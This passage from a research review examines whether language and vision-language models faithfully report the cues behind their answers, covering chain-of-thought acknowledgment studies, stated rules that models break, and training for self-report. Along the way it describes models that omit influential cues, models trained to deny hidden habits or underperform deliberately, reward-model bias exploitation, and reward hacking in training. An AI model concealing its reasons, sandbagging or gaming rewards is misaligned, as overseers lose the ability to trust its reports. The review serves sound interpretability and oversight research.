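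The model may also have learned a new shortcut. In every training picture, the conspicuous feature pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could do well by rejecting the answer it pointed to. This would raise accuracy on the test but lower it on ordinary questions, where the conspicuous feature is usually a good guide. Mixing ordinary questions into the training makes this shortcut much less useful. After this mixed training, the model still reached 64.8% on the unseen cues and lost only 6.7 points on ordinary questions, so at least part of the improvement seems real.

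*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) found that 18 vision-language models were worse at telling whether an object was present when it appeared in unexpected surroundings or was missing from expected ones. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), models had to count things in altered versions of familiar pictures, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. Their average accuracy was 17.05%, and removing the backgrounds raised it by 21 percentage points.

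There is less evidence on newer models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and describes links between objects and backgrounds as a continuing cause of errors in such models. It proposes training a model to stop reporting an object when only the usual background is present, while preserving correct answers when the object is there. This reduced these errors in most tests. But both Qwen models are small by 2026 standards, and the SpuriVerse scores come from models of mid-2025 or earlier, so neither result shows how much the strongest models of late 2026 rely on the background.

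## Asking language and vision-language models what they relied on, 2023 to 2026

A user can ask a chat model why it gave an answer, and the reply could name a cue that nobody had suspected or that a heatmap could not show. Since 2023, researchers have tested how often models mention the cues that affect their answers. The rate ranges from zero to over 90%, depending on the cue and the model.

### Inserting a cue into the question

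Most of these studies use a design that Turpin and others introduced in 2023. The researchers add a cue to a question and then read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied the design in four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without the cue and record the answer.
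2. Ask it again with the cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the answer the cue suggests.
4. Have another language model judge whether the reasoning credits the cue with changing the answer.

The result is an acknowledgment rate:

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning credits the cue}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

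One question asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly chose the Mississippian culture without the cue, but switched to the Hohokam when the prompt included the professor's opinion. A response counts as acknowledging the cue if it favours the Mississippian culture at first and then defers to the professor. It does not count if it simply describes the Hohokam as temple-mound builders or only repeats the professor's opinion.

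The first three steps are a counterfactual test, so the researchers have good but imperfect evidence of what changed the answer before they read the explanation. Models also switched answers on about 1% to 5% of questions for unrelated reasons, such as small changes in wording, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when there was an effective cue. A few of the explanations that omit the cue may therefore be accurate.

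### Reasoning models and cues in text

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length, with seven models that lacked this training. The table shows acknowledgment rates for five kinds of cue.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
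| A black square beside one option, as beside the right answers in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A wrong answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| A user who doubts the answer and asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The reasoning models did much better on the first three cues, but all the models failed on the last. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model acknowledged the professor's influence only 7% of the time.

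The difference may come from what training rewards. Training rewarded DeepSeek-R1 mainly for correct final answers, whereas developers of ordinary chat models often use a second model to score the whole response, including the reasoning. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it preferred the ones that left out the cue. This is indirect evidence, because they used GPT-4o in place of scoring models they could not access. The result fits the earlier argument that training on reasons people find convincing teaches a model to give such reasons, regardless of what determined its answer.

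Later studies found widely varying acknowledgment rates. In 2025, Chen and others tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports the rates from that study as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions with the same six kinds of cue. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

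Results may vary between studies partly because researchers use different methods to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 responses, the overall acknowledgment rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. The first figure may be too high, because a keyword can appear without the model crediting the cue. Even so, a user who sees only the final answer will miss many cues that the model mentioned in its thinking text.

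### Cues inserted into pictures

In all these experiments, the cue was a piece of text that the model could easily repeat. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended the design to pictures. It used 100 questions about which of two objects, each marked with a coloured box, was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around one option. Others were in the picture, such as a hint written on it, a thicker box around one object, or the objects' left-right order.

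GPT-4.1 sorted each chain of thought by whether it gave the cue as a reason, mentioned the cue without relying on it, or left it out. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, gave the cue as a reason far more often than the other models, whose rate was close to zero. But even these models mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the order of the objects.

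Another warning sign was a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning before it. In one explanation, the model wrote that the refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than the door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such contradictions were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so they could alert a reader even if the model never mentioned the cue. They were rarer when the cue was in the picture.

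### Waterbirds and hair colour

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested 12 vision-language models on two familiar datasets without inserting an artificial cue such as thicker boxes. In Waterbirds, the background is the cue for the type of bird, and in the collection of celebrity photographs, gender is the cue for whether someone has blond hair.

For each dataset, they compared accuracy on pictures where the cue pointed to the right answer with accuracy on pictures where it pointed to the wrong one. They also counted how often the cue appeared in the chain of thought as at least part of the reason for the answer. The table shows eight of the 12 models.

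| Model | Birds, background right | Birds, background wrong | Surroundings given as a reason | Hair, gender right | Hair, gender wrong | Gender given as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 72% | 54% | 81% | 91% | 89% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 98% | 85% | 72% | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 75% | 88% | 92% | 82% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 97% | 49% | 41% | 94% | 88% | 0% |
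| LLaVA-CoT | 95% | 36% | 94% | 94% | 87% | 0% |
| VLM-R1 | 93% | 29% | 83% | 85% | 89% | 0% |
| QVQ-72B | 96% | 62% | 88% | 93% | 85% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% | 92% | 87% | 0% |

On Waterbirds, every model gave the surroundings as a reason, at rates from 41% to 94%. Models without reasoning training, such as the two InternVL models, also did this, although they had almost never mentioned the inserted cues. On hair colour, 11 of the 12 models never gave gender as a reason, and the other did so 1% of the time. Many models mentioned the person's gender, but not as a reason for their answer.

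The contrast is striking, but the two tests are not equally demanding. Suppose a model follows the cue on a share p of the pictures and ignores it on the rest, where its accuracy is a. When the cue points to the right answer, its accuracy is p + (1 − p)a. When the cue points to the wrong answer, its accuracy is (1 − p)a. The difference is

$$[\,p + (1-p)a\,] - (1-p)a = p$$

In this simple picture, the drop in accuracy is the share of answers that the cue decided. The largest drop on hair colour was 10 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A faithful model with that drop would cite gender as a reason about 10% of the time, not the 70% or 80% seen on Waterbirds. A rate of zero still looks like an omission, though a much smaller one than it appears in the table. Some of the drop may also come from other differences between the two sets of photographs, which show different people. VLM-R1 was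 even slightly more accurate when gender pointed to the wrong answer.

On Waterbirds, the same calculation suggests that most models cited the background more often than the background decided the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 7 points lower when the background did not match the bird, but cited the background for 70% of the pictures. These explanations may still be true, because a background can support an answer that the model would have given anyway. With the inserted cues, the researchers had counted only answers that the cue changed. They could not do that here because the pictures did not come in pairs that differed only in background.

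### Whether models name the cues that sound reasonable

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models tend to name a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable. Water is sensible evidence for a waterbird, but gender is a poor reason to call someone's hair blond. This would also explain why models mention a written hint but not the thickness of a box. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and say they have no theory of why models name some cues more readily than others.

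If the hypothesis is right, the high rates on Waterbirds are weaker evidence of faithful explanation than they seem. Like the 2016 system that learned from people's descriptions of birds, a model could mention water only because people often do. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar argument about people's accounts of their own choices.

Across all 12 models, the drop in accuracy was almost unrelated to how often a model cited the surroundings, with a correlation of about −0.1. If the explanations reflected how much each model relied on the background, the models with the largest drops should have cited the surroundings most often. VLM-R1 lost 64 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 11, yet they cited the surroundings for 83% and 81% of the pictures, respectively. Twelve models are too few to settle the question, and models differ in how much they write. But a developer could not have used these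 explanations to tell which models depended heavily on the background.

In the cow and camel example, this suggests that a chat model might well mention the sand, since sand is reasonable evidence for a camel. A hospital's metal token or a copyright tag would be much harder to justify as evidence. If the hypothesis holds, models are most likely to leave out cues like these, which are also the ones a developer would most want to know about.

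### Naming a cue and following it anyway

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues tested in *Beyond What They Say* (November 2026) whether models that mention a cue resist it. They showed models pictures of coloured polygons and asked questions such as what colour the eight-sided one was. In one version, they added a mark to the picture suggesting a wrong answer, and in a second they also added a sentence suggesting the same wrong answer. They counted an error when the model chose that answer, and a silent error when its explanation also mentioned neither cue.

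They analysed only pictures that a model had labelled correctly without any cue:

| Model | Pictures | Errors, mark only | Errors, mark and text | Silent errors, mark only | Silent errors, mark and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 | 49 | 40 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 | 33 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 | 16 | 7 | 11 |

The extra sentence made almost all of Qwen2.5-VL's answers wrong, but silent errors fell from 40 to 6 because the model now acknowledged the cue while still following it. A developer who counted only silent errors would wrongly conclude that the sentence had made the model much safer.

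The explanations were also incomplete. Qwen2.5-VL made 49 errors when both cues were present. In explaining them, it named only the text 35 times, only the mark in the picture 3 times, both 5 times and neither 6 times. The mark alone had caused 44 errors, but only 8 of the 49 explanations mentioned it. A model can seem open about what influenced it while omitting the visual cue. The experiment cannot show whether the model failed to notice the mark or noticed it but did not report it.

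The researchers told the models to list their visual evidence and acknowledge any cues before answering, but this did not reliably help. On 40 polygon pictures, Qwen2.5-VL's silent errors fell from 6 to 0, but it still made 39 errors. On 65 photographs of recoloured objects, the same instruction raised its error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues describe the main result as a counterexample, not a general law. Adding the sentence made the wrong suggestion both stronger and easier to mention. The pattern also did not hold everywhere. In the experiment with recoloured objects, both errors and silent errors rose in all four models. The four models are small, but newer commercial ones also followed the cues in some tests. A model listed as gpt-6-luna chose the endorsed wrong answer on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned a cue, but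 it resisted the cues on all 48 recoloured photographs.

### Reading the explanation without knowing the cue

The judges in these experiments knew which cue to look for, but a developer searching for an unknown shortcut does not. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They used mathematics problems that appeared entirely inside a picture and added a misleading hint as the only informative text, so any reliance on text was reliance on the hint.

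Another model judged the chains of thought in two setups. In one, it was told that there might be a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, it was not told about a hint and judged whether the original model had relied mainly on the text or the picture.

For reasoning models, the informed reader did better because these models often mentioned the hint. The uninformed reader struggled because the models' long, fluent reasoning seemed to come from the picture. For models without reasoning training, the uninformed reader did better. These models' short explanations seldom mentioned the hint, but they often noticeably contradicted the picture. Better reasoning can therefore make an unsuspected cue harder to spot.

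The study also found that models often reached their final answer before writing any reasoning or within the first few steps. Later steps mostly reinforced that answer, although reasoning models corrected themselves more often. Much of a chain of thought may therefore justify an answer the model has already chosen.

### Rules that models state and then break

Another way to test a self-explanation is to ask the model for a rule and check whether its answers follow that rule. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five vision-language models how much of an object must be red before it should be called red. They then showed the models line drawings with different shares of the surface coloured in. If a model states a threshold of 50% but answers "red" for an apple that is 30% red, its answer contradicts its stated rule.

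GPT-5-mini broke its own stated rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a typical colour, like an apple. In one response it set a threshold of 50%, described the apple as mostly white, and still answered "red". It could estimate the coloured share quite accurately, so an error in estimating it does not explain the answer. All five models followed their rules more closely for abstract shapes, which have no typical colour, by 5 to 32 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for the density of lines in the drawings. The models apparently used the object's typical colour as a cue, which their stated rules left out.

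The evidence is mixed for Nemitz and colleagues' conclusion that people, unlike models, keep to their rules. People who stated their rule at the start named an average threshold of 60%, but in practice began to use the colour's name at about 33%. When the drawings were half coloured, only about 30% of people's answers agreed with the thresholds they had stated. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate coloured areas, but the studies they cite found overestimates of only 10% to 20%. The better-supported difference is that people, unlike the models, treated apples and abstract shapes alike.

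Models also misjudge which inputs they need. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, September 2026) tested ten models by giving them only part of the evidence, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. Each model named the film's genres and predicted what it would answer if it also had the poster. The researchers then supplied the poster and compared the new answer with the prediction.

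In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, answers changed more often than the models had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. On the film task, the typical model changed its answer on 70.1% of items. The typical model predicted a change on no more than 9.6% of items in any of the four tasks.

These figures call for some caution, because a model that has not seen the poster has little basis for naming a different answer, and the instructions described repeating its answer as normal if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that hint for two models, the predicted rate of change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. The models could also have reported insufficient evidence without guessing what the poster showed, but they seldom did, even when the new input later changed their answer.

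When the models had both inputs, their self-reports overstated how often one alone would have been enough. These reports implied that the plot summary alone would have led to the same answer for 48.8% of films, but it did so for 25.5%. A classifier's developer would face the same problem if a model's explanation implied that the animal was enough and the background made no difference.

### Rules invented after training

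All these models learned mostly from text and pictures that people made, whereas a classifier learns from labelled examples that don't state the rule. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (Ryd, 2026) describes experiments closer to the classifier's situation. The researchers trained two small language models to solve tasks in one step, with no written working, and then asked them to explain what they were doing.

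The researchers designed one task so that the answer depended on a step they could check. Each example came with two tables. The first gave a number for each of several Greek letters, and the second gave a colour for each number. If alpha is 12, beta is 5 and the number 7 is green, the right answer for alpha and beta is "green". The model had to subtract one number from the other, but the instructions never mentioned subtraction. The tables changed in every example, so memorising them didn't help. A correct explanation had to mention the subtraction.

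The other three tasks were chess puzzles, sorting numbers, and an invented board game in which a piece can capture its opponent only from certain squares. The models improved at all four tasks during training, but they generally could not give the real rules and invented wrong ones instead. For the board game, one model made up a condition about the square between the two pieces.

The models described the sorting rule, but not reliably, and sometimes claimed to have sorted the numbers alphabetically. Even the correct descriptions may have been guesses, since increasing order is the obvious way to sort a list. In a variant of the table task that required addition, the trained model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training.

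Ryd reports that both models learned to play the board game through reinforcement learning, but neither learned to state its rules, even though they could write out their reasoning freely. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, played well but kept writing that it did not know the rules.

A single network had learned to make the decision without learning to describe it. This supports the claim that a model may compute its explanation separately from its decision, but the training was unusually narrow. The models that could sort a list were noticeably worse at inserting one number into a sorted list, so they may never have learned a general rule that they could put into words. Long training on chess moves also damaged models' ability to talk coherently about chess. Larger models with broader training might do better.

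### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

Self-explanations can still carry useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its answers to similar cases. One model read a description of a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and gave an answer with an explanation. A second model, the observer, then predicted the first model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

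If the observer's accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the score is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has closed a third of the gap to perfect prediction.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the score ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. To check whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model's own explanation therefore contained information that another model could not supply from the question and answer alone.

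A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models, but only slightly. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. In all five families, other models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the help came from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all the observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

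In a task about predicting people's income, misleading explanations were no more common when the two cases differed in sex, race or age, but they were more common when the cases differed in education or occupation. This is evidence against the idea that models hide their use of gender, which the example above suggests and the results on hair colour might also suggest. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing complicated judgements. Their cases were written descriptions, so the result may not apply to photographs.

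An explanation can also score well on average while missing a shortcut. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels by the background, but its explanations cite the presence or absence of a hump. An observer who believed the explanations would predict its label correctly for 95% of photographs from the same collection, because the background matches the animal in 95% of them. The observer would be wrong on the exceptions, such as cows on sand. Mayne and colleagues took their similar cases from the original datasets, which keeps the comparisons realistic but preserves many of the correlations between features. Changing only one or two features breaks some of these correlations, but is not designed to break the ones a shortcut depends on.

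The positive result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments with invented rules. Judging a patient's risk from a written description draws on knowledge that appears often in the model's training text, whereas the rules of the board game appeared nowhere in it. A model fine-tuned on labelled photographs could be closer to the board-game case if it picks up a cue that people seldom write about. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, also find that free-text explanations generally contain too little information to account for a model's output, and that larger or more accurate models are only slightly better.

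Explanations become more useful when someone tests them. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked models which change to a text would have led to a different answer. The suggestions were plausible, but some left the answer unchanged when the researchers tried them. They therefore had the model make varied suggestions and kept only those that changed its answer. This was on average 16 times faster than computing SHAP scores. For a photograph of a camel, a model might suggest replacing the sand with grass, and a developer could make that edit and see whether the label changes.

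## Training models to report what drives their answers, 2024 to 2026

The acknowledgment rates above come from models that were not specifically trained to report what influenced them. Since 2024, researchers have also tested whether models can describe behaviors they learned in training, and have trained models to describe them more accurately. The results are the strongest evidence that a self-explanation can reveal a cue.

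### Describing a learned habit

In 2025, Betley and others trained language models on examples of a habit, without describing it, and then asked the models about themselves. One habit was choosing a gamble, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, over a smaller, certain reward. The models reported that they were risk-seeking, although the questions didn't contain that description either.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with open models. They counted as accurate self-descriptions all of the responses about gambling, 82% of those about a habit of writing insecure code, and about 70% of those about a game in which the model tries to make another player say a secret word. Some questions were easy to guess because they offered only two answers, such as "secure" or "insecure".

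Adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values at a single layer reproduced most of the effect. A constant shift towards "risk" could change both the model's choice between two gambles and its answer to a question about risk, without the model examining its choices. The list for gambling also helped little with questions about code, where only about a fifth of responses were accurate, so the models had not acquired a general ability to describe themselves.

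A shortcut is harder to describe than a general habit because it links one feature of the input to one answer. If a classifier answers "camel" whenever an image contains sand, a useful report would have to describe how strong the link between sand and that answer is.

### Reporting how much each factor counts

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report such strengths as numbers. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. An agent called Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each agent picked the option with the higher score

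$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i \, o_i$$

where o_i is the option's value on attribute i and ω_i is the weight that the agent gives to it. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices by each agent but never the weights.

The researchers used each model's choices between new options to estimate how heavily it weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report those weights. They then trained the models on correct reports for half the agents and tested them on the other half. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones.

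| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never saw the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on correct reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New agents with no taught preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same new agents, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The top row rules out common sense as the source of the accurate reports. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means they accounted for about 55%. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because the researchers estimated the weights from a limited number of choices. Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation anyone has found in people.

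The bottom two rows are harder to interpret. Nobody had taught the models what these new agents liked, so ordinary ideas about a character could have shaped both the choices and the reports. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect. Learning to make the choices may instead have taught them to give matching descriptions.

A developer who wants to know what drives the earlier two-number classifier would learn from a report of this kind that the background weight is three times the animal weight. But the models reported on attributes they were given in a list, so the developer would first have to add "background" to it.

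### Learning from what happens when a cue is removed

A developer may also want to know whether a particular cue changed a particular answer. In June 2026, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to report this. In their main task, the language model Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that included a line such as "Hint: A". The method has four steps:

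1. Ask the original model each question with the hint and again without it, and record both answers.
2. Turn each pair of answers into an explanation. If the model answers A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation is that the answer would change to B if the hint were removed.
3. Train the model to give this explanation when someone asks what removing the hint would do, while holding its ordinary answers steady.
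4. Ask the trained model the test questions with and without the hint, and compare its explanations with its new answers.

The third step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(e \mid q)\bigr] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here q is the question about removing the hint and e is the correct explanation. In the second term, x is an ordinary question and y is an answer to it. The original model gives the probabilities p₀, and the model being trained gives p. KL measures how much these two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

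Across the three tasks that Guo and colleagues studied, the original model gave the correct explanation only 14% to 18% of the time, even with a few worked examples in the prompt. After training, 88% of its explanations on the hint task matched its behaviour. To count as a match, an explanation had to get both the change and the new answer right.

The second term did not keep the model's behaviour entirely unchanged. On about a fifth of the questions, the trained model gave a different answer from the original, either with the hint or without it, so an explanation that was correct for the original model could be wrong for the trained one. Where that happened, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time, although all the explanations it was trained on described the original model's behaviour.

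The other two tasks gave similar results. In one, the model judged who was at fault in personal stories from Reddit, and the cue was an instruction placed before the story. Its explanations matched its current behaviour in 82% of the disputed cases. In the other, the model decided whether to refuse a request, and the cue was a description of the user's role. Its explanations matched its current behaviour in only 63% of the disputed cases. The refusal task was harder because the model wrote a free response, which another model then had to classify.

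Guo and colleagues tested whether the trained model's behaviour had simply become easier to predict. They trained a second copy of the original model on the trained model's new answers and explanations. The copy correctly predicted the trained model's behaviour in 78.5% of cases, while the trained model correctly predicted its own in 88%.

They also tested whether the parts of the network that affect the model's answer also affect its explanation. They took two questions with the same hint, one where removing the hint would change the answer and one where it would not. They copied the internal values at a single layer and word from one question into the other, and measured how much this changed the model's answer and its explanation. Across all the layers and words they tried, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89. In a model trained without the second term, the correlation was 0.53,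 and that model's explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

Some correlation was to be expected because the question about the hint contains the whole original question, so the model reads the same words in both cases. The gap between 0.89 and 0.53 is therefore better evidence than 0.89 alone, and it suggests that the trained model came to use much the same internal information for answering and explaining.

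When Guo and colleagues deliberately made some of the training explanations wrong, the effect survived as long as at least 70% agreed with the model's current behaviour, but collapsed at 60%. They also trained Qwen on explanations from a different model, Llama, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The researchers also report results that do not fit their account of when the effect appears, and call that account incomplete.

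### Why the training signal is no longer the same

The argument against self-explanation depends on human explanations giving the same training signal for any two classifiers that agree on the training data. It does not apply to Guo and colleagues' method, because that method's training signal includes answers to altered inputs, on which the two classifiers can differ.

Suppose one classifier follows the background and another follows the animal, and both label a photograph of a cow on grass "cow". If someone replaces the grass with sand, the first answers "camel" and the second still answers "cow". The correct explanation for the first is that the answer would change, and for the second that it would not. In symbols, the explanation network E now minimises

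$$\sum_i \ell\bigl(E(x_i), \; (f(x_i), f(x_i'))\bigr)$$

where x_i′ is the altered photograph. Two classifiers that agree on every x_i can still disagree on x_i′, so they no longer have to produce the same explanations.

The method also avoids the problem of reasons that merely sound convincing, because each training explanation comes from two recorded answers, not from reasons someone wrote. The internal measurements are evidence against the claim that a model must compute its explanations separately from its decisions, at least after this kind of training.

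But the questioner still has to name the cue. A developer who suspects the grass can replace it and see whether the label changes, without training the model to predict the result. The training would be more useful if a model that had learned to report some cues could then report others. Guo and colleagues did not test this, because they trained and tested each model on a single task with a single kind of cue.

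The skill did extend to new subject matter, though the cue was still a hint. The researchers taught the model answers to invented questions full of nonsense words, without explanations. The model then explained the effect of hints with 90.5% accuracy on those questions and 79.8% accuracy on nonsense questions it had never seen.

The method also needs a cue that changes the answer only some of the time. If a classifier strictly followed the background rule, swapping the background would change every label, and "the answer would change" would always be correct. The model could learn to repeat that without learning anything about itself. A network that uses both the bird and the background, like those trained on Waterbirds, would be a better subject.

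Attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of an input affects a model's output, can be used to train explanations without specifying a cue in advance. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared the parts of the input that mattered most for a model's answer with those that mattered most for its explanation. They then trained models to prefer explanations for which the two rankings were similar. This made the rankings more similar without reducing accuracy, and the gains carried over to other subjects. Ordinary training on the same data was less effective. A model trained this way would still be subject to the weaknesses of the attribution method, though. If the scores miss the influence of a blurred background, for example, the training would not encourage the model to mention it.

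### Asking without naming a cue

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) described a method that lets a developer ask a model an open question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics. The researchers made hundreds of copies of one language model, usually Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and trained each copy to have a different known habit, such as always choosing the cheapest home or introducing mistakes when asked to fix spelling.

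They then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own habit. In a further round, they trained the adapter to produce accurate descriptions rather than invented ones. To examine a new model derived from the same original, a developer attaches the finished adapter and asks the same general questions.

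This also changes the training signal, because the copies receive the same question but have different correct answers. A single plausible reply would be wrong for nearly all of them, so the adapter can succeed only by using differences between the copies' internal values.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden habits. Another language model questioned each one using the adapter or another tool, then made ten guesses about its habit. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The best competing tool that looked inside the models reached 44%. Ten guesses is generous and the six-point lead is modest, but the models had been trained to deny their habits when asked.

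The adapter gave a less complete picture of a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases in a program that scored its responses. Across 100 questions, the model reported exploiting 16 of these biases with the adapter and 2 without it. It never mentioned their common aim of getting high scores.

The result most relevant to classifiers came from nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. In seven of them, the method identified the willingness to help with harmful requests at least once in five attempts. It never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues were not surprised, because the cipher names had appeared only in users' messages, and the models had never learned to produce them.

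Similarly, a classifier learns to output "camel" but never has to output "sand" when sand is the background of the photograph. The comparison is imperfect because many of the habits in the adapter's training did depend on a condition in the input, such as a request to fix spelling. An adapter trained on copies with planted visual cues might learn to name such conditions. On this evidence, though, a model may report its behavior more readily than what triggers that behavior.

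The adapter also produces false alarms. In a test on two models that deliberately did badly on some tasks, 33.0% of responses with the adapter mentioned doing so, compared with 15.8% for other models that did not do this. If one model in ten did this, a response that mentioned it would be correct about 19% of the time.

The adapter also did worse on habits that the original model already had before the copies were made. It correctly described two hidden habits in 22% and 26% of responses when the researchers added them later, but in only 8% to 10% when the habits had been there throughout. This matters because a shortcut often comes from a model's main training. In *Introspection Adapters*, accuracy on new habits similar to the training ones rose from 37.7% to 77.3% as model size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

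### Whether accurate reports show introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that researchers had been too quick to conclude that models can observe their own internal states. A model may predict a fact about itself from the input alone, as an outsider could. They re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal values. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models.

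Researchers also revisited experiments in which models detected tampering with their internal values. Three open models could not reliably distinguish this from tampering with the prompt's text. The models may have detected only that something was odd.

Singh and colleagues also argue that even if a model has information about itself that no outsider can get from the input, using it need not be introspection. A model that labels a film review "positive" also gets its answer from its internal values, and nobody calls that introspection. In their view, introspection requires one process that monitors another, and behaviour alone cannot establish that such a monitoring process exists.

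This objection is weaker against the results from trained models. Singh and colleagues set such models aside because training may install a new mechanism for one task instead of developing a general ability. A developer who wants to find a shortcut needs accurate reports and may not care whether they count as introspection. The input alone also can't easily explain why the reports from Guo's model matched its current behaviour, since the old and new versions received the same questions. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and others, had already reported similar results in models that learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could, and that adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed.

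A more serious worry is that the mechanisms may be task-specific. If training teaches a model only how hints affect its answers, there is no reason to expect it to report accurately how a watermark affects them.

### Penalising what a model admits

Training can also make models less open about what they are doing. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

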